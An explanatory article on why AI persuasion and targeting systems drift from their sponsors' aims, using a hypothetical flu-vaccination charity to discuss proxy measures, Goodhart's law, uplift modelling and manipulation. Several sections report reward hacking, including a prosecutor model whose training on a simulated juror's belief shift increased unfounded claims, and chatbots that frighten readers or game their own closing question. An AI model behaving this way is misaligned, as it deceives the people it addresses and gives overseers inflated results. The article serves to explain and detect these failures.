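# Why AI systems optimised to persuade or target people depart from their designers' aims, and how to detect it

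## What a persuasion system optimises and what its sponsor wants

An AI persuasion system is software that selects whom to approach, what to say and which message to keep, in order to change what people believe or do. Political campaigns use such systems to find voters and donors, companies use them to sell, and health bodies use them to raise vaccination rates. *What’s Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) defines automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then deliver targeted interventions meant to shape their behaviour. The term covers online advertising, search, recommendations and news feeds. Persuasion systems now also include chatbots. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one that promoted flu vaccination to older people in Hong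 Kong.

A computer cannot directly improve "public health" or "support for the bill". Somebody has to choose a quantity that a machine can record, such as clicks or answers to a survey question, and the system improves that instead. The quantity can therefore improve without advancing the goal of the sponsor (the organisation that runs or pays for the campaign).

### The parts of the system

Most influence systems have four parts, though one company may supply several of them.

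A scoring model takes what the sponsor knows about each person and returns a number. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* describes one from Geisinger, an American health-care provider, whose researchers tested it on the records of 604,389 people. The model predicts who would suffer complications from flu, and is more accurate than older risk scores. The score does not measure whether a reminder would bring that person to a clinic.

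A message model writes the text or selects it from a set of drafts. Many senders use A/B testing, in which they show different versions to different people and keep the one that does better. Benn and Lazar point out that this lets a sender find the most effective message for each group without building a psychological profile of anyone.

A platform such as an email service, a government letter system or an advertising network delivers the message. On an advertising network, the sponsor does not fully control who sees which message, because automated auctions allocate ad space based partly on predictions of who will click.

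The feedback loop uses people's reactions to update the other three parts. Scores rise for people who resemble those who reacted, the message model shifts towards messages that drew reactions, and the platform looks for more of the same audience. Since all three update on one number, a fault in that number affects every part of the system and shapes the data it collects next. For example, if only likely clickers receive messages, the sponsor learns only about them.

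### A flu campaign

A hypothetical health charity has 100,000 people on its list and money to contact 25,000 of them before winter. Its **advocacy goal**, the change it wants in the world, is flu vaccinations that would not otherwise have happened.

The sponsor of a vaccination campaign wants it to produce vaccinations that would not otherwise happen. *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Immunocompromised Individuals* describes a Danish trial that randomly assigned citizens aged 18 to 64 with chronic conditions to receive either no letter or one of six electronic letters. National registries showed who had a flu vaccination by 1 January 2024. Among participants with diabetes, according to *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*, the letters raised the vaccination rate by 9.1 percentage points, or one additional vaccination for every 11 people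 who received a letter. Counting every vaccinated recipient would have greatly overstated the letters' effect, because the overall vaccination rate in this group was 43 per cent and many of these people would have been vaccinated without a letter.

The charity also needs a **measured objective**, or proxy, which is the number that the system will increase in place of the goal. Its staff could count clicks on the booking link, which arrive within hours, or vaccinations among the people contacted, if the health service will share its records. Or a chatbot could talk with people and ask them at the end how likely they are to get vaccinated. Published research uses more than one of these kinds of measure. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* cites reviews in which chatbots improved attitudes and intentions, and finds the evidence on actual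 vaccination more limited. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a trial across 180 school classes in China, counted parents who had their daughters vaccinated against human papillomavirus or booked an appointment within two weeks. They made up 7.1 per cent of the group with the chatbot and 1.8 per cent of the group without it. This measure is firmer than intention, but it includes bookings that may not have led to vaccination.

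Suppose the charity settles on vaccinations among those contacted. The count includes people who need no reminder, such as a retired nurse who goes every October, so the measure differs from the goal before the system sends any messages. A mismatch that exists before optimisation begins is called **misspecification**. **Drift** is a widening of the gap, or a growing side effect, as optimisation proceeds. If the charity had picked clicks, the first people to click might mostly have been people who meant to book. After ten rounds of updates, the message model might choose alarming subject lines more often, which many people open out of worry but few act on. Clicks would have risen without a corresponding rise in vaccinations, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure).

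Two more terms help describe the choice of 25,000 names from 100,000. **Propensity** is the predicted chance that a person will do the desired thing, whatever the cause. The retired nurse's might be 0.95. **Uplift**, which statisticians also call an individual or conditional treatment effect, is how much contact changes that chance. The nurse's uplift is close to zero. A reminder might raise a forgetful man's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, an uplift of 0.2. Uplift can also be negative, because some people, known in the trade as "do not disturbs" (Benn and Lazar), react against being targeted. "Propensity" has a second meaning in the safety literature, where *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean how often a model produces manipulative cues.

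Nobody can observe uplift in a single person, because each person either gets the letter or does not. To estimate it, the sponsor needs to compare the people it contacts with a **holdout group** of people randomly excluded from the campaign. The Danish patients who got no letter formed such a group. The 75,000 people the charity cannot afford to contact would not be a valid holdout group, because they were left out based on the model's scores rather than at random.

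### Training the model that writes

Some developers train the model that writes the messages, rather than only choosing among finished ones. The usual method is **reinforcement learning (RL)**, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each (the reward) and is adjusted to score higher. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to argue as prosecutors in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A second language model played the juror and reported a probability of conviction, between 0 and 1, after each of three speeches. The reward was almost entirely the belief shift, which is the juror's final probability minus its starting one. A move from 0.1 to 0.6 added 0.5 to the prosecutor's reward.

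The juror here is a **simulated audience**, a language model that plays a voter, customer or juror in place of a person. Wei and colleagues also used an **automated judge**, a language model that labels messages. It marked several things, including claims with no basis in the case evidence. The number of these claims increased during training as the belief shift grew.

A **reward model** predicts the score that an output would receive. Say the charity has 5,000 old messages and readers' ratings of each. A model trained on those ratings can estimate how readers would rate a new message, and the charity can use the estimate to pick the best of twenty drafts or as the reward to train the writing model. Either way, the charity is optimising for predicted ratings, which may be wrong in ways that the writing model comes to exploit.

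Each of these substitutes saves money but measures the goal less directly. A charity that trained its system on simulated conversations would be assuming that a simulated person's belief predicts a real person's, that the belief leads to a clinic visit, and that the person would not have gone anyway.

### Deceit, failure and unwanted success

Public discussion of AI persuasion often mixes up three kinds of trouble that call for different remedies.

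A sponsor may intend to deceive, as when a fraudster runs a chatbot that poses as a bank. The system already does what its sponsor wants, so a better choice of measure would not stop the deception. That is a task for the police, the platforms and the companies that provide the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents attempts of this sort to change political opinions or extract money, but finds limited systematic evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread, or effective relative to human-made content.

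A system may also fail to persuade. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects real-world influence to fall well short of what experiments suggest. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign must first win people's attention and then change views they already hold. AI may still be cheaper than traditional campaigning. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. A failure to persuade tends to be noticed, because the sponsor's own figures stay flat.

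Unwanted success, in which the system scores well while doing something its sponsor did not want, is harder to notice because a good score gives nobody an obvious reason to look further. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which a system can come to manipulate people although no designer intended it. It may imitate manipulative passages in its training data, or it may be rewarded for human reactions such as approval, clicks or viewing time, which manipulation can increase. In the paper's example, a recommender rewarded for engagement steers people into a long video series, which they finish because they have already put in the hours. The paper treats a system as having an incentive for any behaviour that raises its reward in training. The system may never act on that incentive because it lacks the data or capacity, but designers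 who check only for bad intentions will miss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives cases of products, including some AI companions, that developers optimised for engagement and that fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

Deception that starts as an accident can become deceit on the sponsor's part. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. They cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that people who pursue an aim and are reckless about the means can be manipulating others without being aware of it. A charity that reads an audit showing that its system invented many statistics, and leaves the system running, can no longer call the inventions an accident.

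### Persuasion and manipulation

To decide what counts as unwanted, we need to distinguish fair from unfair influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes them by how the influence works. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The charity's letter is rationally persuasive if it gives last winter's hospital figures and the clinic's opening hours, but deceptive if it invents an outbreak in the recipient's street. A chatbot that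 exploits a lonely man's fear of being a burden may manipulate him even if everything it says is true.

Simon distinguishes **persuasion**, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from **manipulation**, which influences them by deceiving them instead. El-Sayed and colleagues call both "persuasion". Simon's usage is more useful to a sponsor, who needs separate words for what to permit and what to forbid, provided that manipulation also covers bypassing people's judgement without lying.

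The same paper separates process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation does process harm whatever its outcome, because it impairs a person's own reasoning. A charity could therefore do wrong by frightening people into a vaccination that was good for them. Outcome harm can follow even from honest persuasion. For example, good arguments for a healthier diet may lead someone into an eating disorder.

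El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Researchers also disagree about the role of secrecy. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, because people cannot consent to or resist an influence they do not notice. Benn and Lazar deny that manipulation must be covert, as many weaknesses of judgement persist even when we know about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) supports their view with the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but are commonly called manipulative.

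The encyclopedia also gives counterexamples to other definitions. Defining manipulation as any influence that does not work through reason would include graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would condemn. Defining it as trickery leaves out nagging, and defining it as pressure leaves out quiet misdirection. Philosophers also disagree about whether nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any, are manipulative. A surgeon who mentions a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate is telling the truth but also influencing the decision. Some defenders of nudges reply that every choice has to be framed somehow. The encyclopedia seems right to answer that people's inability to avoid some accidental influence does not by itself justify exerting it on purpose.

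A much-cited definition of manipulation by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum requires the manipulator to act intentionally, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether the concept applies to a system's output when no human user intended the influence. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues avoids this question because it is based on the output and its likely effect. This is an advantage in an audit, since auditors can read a system's messages but can't directly observe the intent behind them.

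### What the charity would refuse

The charity cannot wait for philosophers to agree, but it can write down what it would reject even if vaccinations rose:

- false claims about flu or the vaccine, and a chatbot that passes itself off as a nurse
- pressure on anxious, bereaved or isolated people
- messages that leave recipients less willing to accept this vaccine or others
- a rise in complaints, or in people leaving the list.

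It needs a **guardrail measure** for each of these, a quantity that the system does not maximise but that must not get worse. Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as making μ_T − μ₀ as large as possible while keeping L at or above a chosen floor, L₀. Here μ₀ is the listener's belief at the start, μ_T is the belief after the last message, and L is a score for how acceptable the messages were. L has to be measured separately from the change in belief. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to sway people, so a modest effect does not show that the messages were free of manipulation.

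The charity first chooses the measure, then the people. It hands the messages to a platform for delivery, trains the model that writes them and lets the system learn from users. After that, it measures the effect on people, audits the messages and the model for tactics that nobody asked for, and decides whether to continue, change something or stop. Some later steps need early preparation. For example, the charity has to set up the holdout group before the first message goes out.

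## Choosing the number to optimise

The charity first has to decide whether to count clicks, answers at the end of a chat, or vaccinations. Clicks and answers arrive within a day, while vaccination records are closer to the goal but take months to arrive.

Errors in a measure do more damage when they change the order in which it ranks the letters. If a measure overstated every letter's effect by the same amount, the charity would be too optimistic about its results but would still keep the right letter. If an error changes the order, the system keeps a worse letter and searches for others like it.

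### How a measure misses the goal

The most common mistake is to count the wrong event, such as clicks that lead to no booking. The charity can check for this by calculating the number of clicks per booking in each round of messages. If it rises from 10 in the first round to 25 in the tenth, the system has probably become better at getting clicks. The ratio can also rise because the keenest people book early, so each round should go to new recipients.

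A measure can also be taken at the wrong time. A chatbot that asks about vaccination at the end of a conversation records what people believe before they have forgotten the arguments or heard the other side. The charity can detect this problem by asking the same people the same question a few weeks later. Some fading is to be expected, and long-term measures have their own difficulties. The charity should worry more if the script that did best on the day comes third a month later.

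If the charity counts everyone who received a letter and got vaccinated, it takes credit for people who would have gone anyway, such as a retired nurse who goes every October. It can detect this with a holdout group, whose members get no letter but are vaccinated almost as often. The count also rewards the system for contacting people who were already likely to get vaccinated (high propensity) rather than those whose chances a letter would raise most (high uplift).

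Finally, a measure can leave out things the sponsor cares about, such as truth, trust and people's right to be left alone. The measure does not change when those things get worse, so the signs appear elsewhere, often late, in complaints, unsubscribe requests or a fact-checker's findings. Unsubscribe requests also understate the annoyance, because many people just delete the messages.

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur et al., 2023) describes tactics from the 2020 US election cycle, such as making a message look like part of an ongoing conversation. A sender that keeps whichever version gets the most opens has a reason to keep that one, since an open counts the same whether or not the recipient was fooled. In the same cycle, donation pages for Donald Trump's campaign had the recurring-payment box already ticked. Donors who overlooked it paid repeatedly, and many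 refunds followed. The box would have looked like a success if judged by money received on the day. Donations net of refunds, measured some months later, would have shown part of the problem, but would have missed the donors who never noticed or never complained.

### Adverts that drew clicks

Voter registration in Britain is a good test of clicks as a metric, because someone who clicks on an advert can then register online in about five minutes. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan, John and colleagues, 2024) reports three randomised trials of adverts aimed at groups with low registration, such as young people, ethnic minorities and private renters. The research team ran one trial alone and the other two with advocacy organisations.

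| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 2019 general | 2021 local | 2021 local |
| Run with | a civic organisation | researchers only | an issue advocacy organisation |
| Unit assigned at random | 879 postcode sectors | 1,981 postcode sectors | individuals, by household |
| Spending on adverts | £7,959 | £6,979 | £282 |
| Times shown | 2,058,431 | 2,983,790 | 15,925 |
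| Clicks | 18,421 | 13,804 | 31 |
| Estimated effect on registration (percentage points) | −0.9 | −2 | +0.1 |

In the first trial, the organisation showed its adverts on Instagram and Snapchat to people aged 18 to 35 for a week before the registration deadline. The researchers randomly picked about half of the postcode sectors to receive the adverts, and later counted the young people on the electoral register in both halves. None of the three estimates differs significantly from zero. The pooled estimate is −0.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.5 to 0.9), so an average benefit of much more than one point is unlikely. Unan and colleagues say the campaigns would probably have looked successful on the usual digital measures.

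The researchers also gave Snapchat half of the budget in the second trial because it had a higher click rate in the first. Nothing in the first trial indicated that Snapchat users who clicked were more likely to register.

The three trials are not equally informative. The third drew only 31 clicks, so it tested adverts that people ignored and provides little evidence about the value of clicks. In the second, the researchers could count only people who both registered and applied for a postal vote. The preprint, *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023), adds that the main analysis of that trial uses only 415 of the 1,981 sectors. It also reports that, in the third trial, about 61 per cent of those not assigned to see the adverts were on the register anyway.

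The first trial is the most informative, but a rough calculation suggests that it could have missed a small, useful effect. The adverts reached 394 sectors with about 1,000 young residents each, or about 400,000 people. If every click had produced a new registration, the rate would have risen by about 4.6 points, which the trial would probably have detected. If one click in ten had produced a new registration, the rise would have been about half a point, too small for the trial to detect. Each new registration would then have cost a little over £4, which many campaigns would consider cheap. The evidence therefore rules out treating clicks as registrations, but it does not prove that the adverts were worthless. In *No Better Than Soup?*, Barrett and McGregor (2025) also report null effects for political adverts on Facebook, on both persuasion and what they call instrumental measures.

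### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the better-known wording, about measures that become targets, to Strathern (1997). It also retells a story from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

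Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They often occur together.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest score favours lucky messages as well as good ones. One of the charity's letters might do well because it arrived on the day the news reported a flu death. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

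The extremal variant appears when selection pushes messages beyond the range anyone has observed. Among the letters the charity's staff wrote, the slightly more urgent ones may have brought more bookings. A system that learned this could write letters far more urgent than any in its data, and readers might take them for a scam. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant especially scary because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

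The causal variant arises when the sponsor changes the measure but this does not change the goal. People who read the charity's page about flu are more likely to get vaccinated, perhaps because an interest in health leads them to do both. Using a competition to attract uninterested visitors would raise readership but not vaccinations. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that intervening on a measure may fail to affect the goal.

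The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. If the charity pays an agency per click, the agency gains from every click, including those from automated programs. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more corrupted it becomes.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because in the regressional case the measure stays related to the goal, and choosing high scorers still helps on average, though by less than the scores suggest. For this case, *Embedded Agency* suggests Bayes' rule, which here means discounting each score in proportion to its unreliability, so that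 a letter tested on 200 people needs a bigger lead than one tested on 20,000. Discounting does not help when the relationship itself has changed, and the charity would then need new data or a different measure.

### The best of twenty messages

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the charity scores 20 drafts on clicks and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that, across possible drafts, clicks (the measure) and extra vaccinations (the goal) are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, where the measure is the goal plus noise, this correlation means that the noise has about ten times the variance of the goal.

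The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft will therefore score about 1.87 on the measure. Its expected position on the goal is the correlation multiplied by that score:

0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations.

The charity gets less than a third of the improvement it sees. There is also about a 28 per cent chance that the winning draft does worse on the goal than the average draft.

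Drafts may also vary in a harmful trait that nobody is scoring, such as how much a letter frightens anxious readers. If that trait's correlation with the measure is 0.5, the winning draft's expected level of fear is 0.5 × 1.87, or about 0.93 standard deviations above average, which is a larger increase than the one in benefit. Testing more drafts increases both but doesn't change the ratio between them. With 1,000 drafts, the winner would be expected to score about 3.24 on the measure, 0.97 on the goal and 1.62 on fear. A charity that considers one standard deviation of fear as bad as one of benefit is good would do better to pick a draft at random.

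The correlations here are invented. A real sponsor would have to estimate its own correlations from past campaigns, but most have never measured the goal for enough messages to do so.

In this model, as long as the correlation is positive and the relationship is a straight line, harder selection on the measure always raises the expected value of the goal, however slowly. Someone relying on this model alone would conclude that a poor measure wastes effort but never makes the goal worse.

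That conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. These are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but may be more common with messages. One draft in a thousand might wrongly tell people that the free vaccine runs out tonight. It could get far more clicks than the others but lose the charity bookings once readers learned the truth, and a search for the highest score is very likely to find it.

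### Reward hacking

Machine-learning researchers use the term **reward hacking** for cases where a system in training finds an effective but unintended way to obtain its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides these cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score itself is flawed, as when a chatbot raises clicks by frightening people. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the setup around it leaves a loophole. For instance, a chatbot that asks its own closing question might learn to end the chat after a "yes" and keep arguing after a "no". The charity would have to change the score to address the frightening messages, but it could ask the closing question through a fixed form that the chatbot cannot alter.

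Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for how a system behaves, for instance a way of writing letters. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

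Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. The robot might neglect the kitchen, but a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, leaving rooms out is dangerous only if they can together outweigh a room the proxy rewards.

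The main theorem shows that if the system may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. With a finite list of policies, some proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. This favours a charity that chooses among twenty approved letters over one whose model may write anything, though it does not guarantee that clicks are an unhackable proxy for those twenty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of only two policies, the optimised one and a reference.

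Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is strict. A single bad pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near it, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For practical evidence, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. In some published cases, the proxy and the true reward first rose together, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. So if clicks and bookings both go up in a pilot, the charity still can't conclude that the tenth round will be safe.

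### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer an explanation for this rise and fall in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource. Once the resource runs out, the machine can raise the attributes in its objective only by taking from the others. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise one in its objective, and score higher.

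Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer wants to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The system's objective includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The values below are chosen to fit these rules, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

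| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Measure (first two) | Goal (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest measure | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the measure and the goal improve together, because the system adds to scarce attributes and takes from plentiful ones. A sponsor that checked midway would find the goal at its highest. After that, the measure gains another 4 points and the goal loses nearly 6. The goal loses almost 2 of those points while the measure gains its last tenth of a point.

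For this result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person wants more of every attribute, that every attribute uses up the shared resource, and that the machine fully optimises a fixed objective. To prove that the person ends up worse off without limit, they also assume that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and that trade-offs become less worthwhile the further they go.

Persuasion meets these assumptions only in part. A letter has limited space and its reader has limited patience, so a line of alarm may push out a line about side effects. But an honest sentence takes up no more room than a false one, so the measure pushes the system towards invention only where false claims score higher than honest ones. Experiments are needed to find out where they do, and the fabricated evidence of Wei and colleagues' prosecutors shows that it can happen, at least with a simulated juror.

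Social media feeds are a real-world version of the example. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences. The ranking amplified divisive posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure, because people may ask for calm analysis and still enjoy the quarrels. But when the two measures disagree, a platform cannot treat engagement as proof that users are satisfied.

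### When a cheap measure is defensible

Sponsors can reasonably reply that an easily measured proxy is often the only signal available in time. The Danish researchers had to wait until January to see who had been vaccinated, but the charity has to choose its second letter in October. If it ignores clicks, its staff will choose by taste, which is also a proxy, and one that nobody has checked. Clicks are also far more numerous than extra vaccinations, so the charity needs fewer recipients to detect a difference between letters. In the calculation above, even a correlation of 0.3 gave an average gain of 0.56 standard deviations over picking a draft at random.

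How far the charity can rely on this reply depends first on whether it has compared clicks with vaccinations letter by letter. People who click may well get vaccinated more often than people who don't, but the letter with the most clicks may still produce no more vaccinations than the others. The charity needs a few past campaigns in which it sent different letters to randomly chosen groups and the letters ranked roughly the same by clicks as by vaccinations. Without that record, it can use clicks to weed out letters that nobody opens, but it has little reason to trust small differences in clicks among the top letters.

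The amount of optimisation also matters. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking means restricting the set of policies or limiting the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works on limiting optimisation power when objectives are misspecified. Choosing once among ten letters that staff have checked for accuracy is mild optimisation, while training a model for thousands of steps on predicted clicks or using a reward model to choose among thousands of drafts is strong optimisation.

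Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two situations in which a partial objective does help. In the first, the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain on the measure is a real gain. The charity can approximate this by keeping the factual claims in its letters the same and letting the system vary only the layout and the time of sending. In the second, people revise the objective often and the machine moves slowly between revisions. This result depends on assuming that the machine lowers an omitted attribute only when it gains something by doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that without this assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the machine off at once. Keeping omitted attributes unchanged is also hard when nobody has a full list of what matters, and the charity's list of things it would refuse is only a start.

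An easily collected measure is hardest to justify when the sponsor never observes the goal itself, or when serious harm could occur before a slower measure revealed it. If a bank is testing two reminders about a free budgeting tool, being wrong for a month would do little harm. A chatbot that talks to bereaved people about changing their wills could do serious harm in that time, even with a high completion rate.

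For the flu campaign, the charity might use bookings to choose between approved letters each week, and judge the whole campaign by comparing vaccinations with those in the holdout group. It would decide in advance how often to check bookings against vaccinations, and what to do if the two measures give different results. If the letter with the most bookings produces no more vaccinations than the plainest one, the charity should stop using bookings to choose letters, even if it is mid-season and bookings are at their highest.

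## Choosing whom to contact: likely responders and people who can be moved

The charity has 100,000 names and can afford 25,000 letters. A model can predict each person's propensity to get vaccinated without error and still select the wrong people, because it doesn't predict how a letter would change what they do. This problem arises whether the charity writes to the people with the highest scores, who seem the most receptive, or to those with the lowest, who seem to need a letter most.

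### Four groups of 25,000

Imagine that the list consists of four equal groups, with these invented vaccination rates:

| Group | Rate without a letter | Rate with a letter | Uplift (percentage points) | Extra vaccinations if all 25,000 get a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Wavering | 40% | 46% | +6 | +1,500 |
| Unlikely | 10% | 11% | +1 | +250 |
| Distrustful | 30% | 27% | −3 | −750 |

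The habitual group has the highest propensity, but writing to it produces no extra vaccinations, even though the charity would record 20,000 vaccinations among the 25,000 recipients. Writing to the group with the lowest baseline (the rate without a letter) produces 250 extra vaccinations, which is no better than choosing 25,000 people at random. Choosing by uplift produces 1,500. If a donor paid for letters to all 100,000 people, the charity would gain only 1,000, because the letters would prevent 750 vaccinations among the distrustful.

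The charity considered using the number of vaccinations among the people contacted as its measure. This count also puts the groups further down the list in a bad order, with 11,500 for the wavering group, 6,750 for the distrustful and 2,750 for the unlikely. A system that learned from it would start with the habitual group and, as the budget grew, reach the distrustful before the unlikely.

Contacting people can put them off. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes a company that contacted subscribers about pricing plans to try to keep them. Within three months, 10 per cent of the customers it contacted had left, compared with 6 per cent of those it did not contact. The message alerted some people to how much they were spending, and seeing a new plan may have prompted others to look at competitors. Losses were highest among customers with erratic or falling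 usage and large charges for exceeding their plan.

### Estimating a change that nobody observes

Real lists do not label people as wavering or distrustful. The charity knows things like age, postcode and past bookings, and has to work out from these whom a letter would move. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with a letter (1 for vaccinated, 0 for not), Y(0) the outcome without one, and X what the charity knows about the person. The uplift for people with characteristics x is

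τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E means the average over all such people.

Uplift is harder to predict than propensity because the charity sees only one of the two outcomes for each person. Developers can compare each propensity prediction with what the person did, but they never observe any individual's actual uplift.

A randomised trial solves the problem for groups. If the charity decides by coin flip who gets a letter (T = 1) and who does not (T = 0), the two halves will be alike on average, and

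τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x].

For women over 60 who skipped last year's vaccine, the uplift from a letter is the vaccination rate among those who got one minus the rate among those who didn't. Ordinary campaign records don't allow this comparison because the recipients weren't chosen at random.

With two or three characteristics, the charity could do the subtraction in a spreadsheet. With thirty, most combinations would contain only a handful of people, and it would need a method for deciding whom to group together. One such method is the causal forest, which Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, applied to reminders for students. It works as follows:

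1. The algorithm draws 3,000 random samples of the trial's participants and builds a decision tree from each. A tree divides people by one characteristic, such as being over or under 50, then divides each part again until the groups reach a minimum size. At each step it picks the division that makes the estimated effect of contact differ most between the parts.
2. For a new person, the algorithm counts how often each trial participant falls in the same final group as that person across the 3,000 trees. Participants who do so often get a large weight.
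3. The estimated uplift is the weighted average outcome of the participants who were in the contacted half, minus the weighted average of the rest.

An ordinary prediction forest splits people by differences in vaccination rates, so on the charity's list it would first separate the habitual from the unlikely. A causal forest splits them by differences in the effect of contact, so it would first try to separate the wavering from the distrustful, even though their baseline vaccination rates are only ten percentage points apart.

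The algorithm also does not use a participant's own outcome to calculate that participant's weight, a safeguard statisticians call honesty. Without it, the forest would split participants where chance had produced a gap, and then count the gap as an effect.

### Checking the ranking

Since nobody can check an uplift score against one person's outcome, analysts check the ranking as a whole. They plot the number of people contacted, in order of score, against the extra vaccinations gained so far. The result is an uplift curve, and one common version of it is the Qini curve. For the four groups, the curves pass through these points:

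| Order of contact | 25,000 letters | 50,000 letters | 75,000 letters | 100,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest uplift first | 1,500 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Highest propensity first | 0 | 1,500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Lowest propensity first | 250 | −500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |

All four curves end at the same point, because the order stops mattering once everyone has a letter. Analysts often summarise a curve by the area between it and the line for random order. This area covers the whole list, so it can be misleading for a sponsor with a fixed budget. The highest-propensity order has a larger area than random order, but it gains nothing with 25,000 letters. The charity should read the curve at the number of letters it can pay for.

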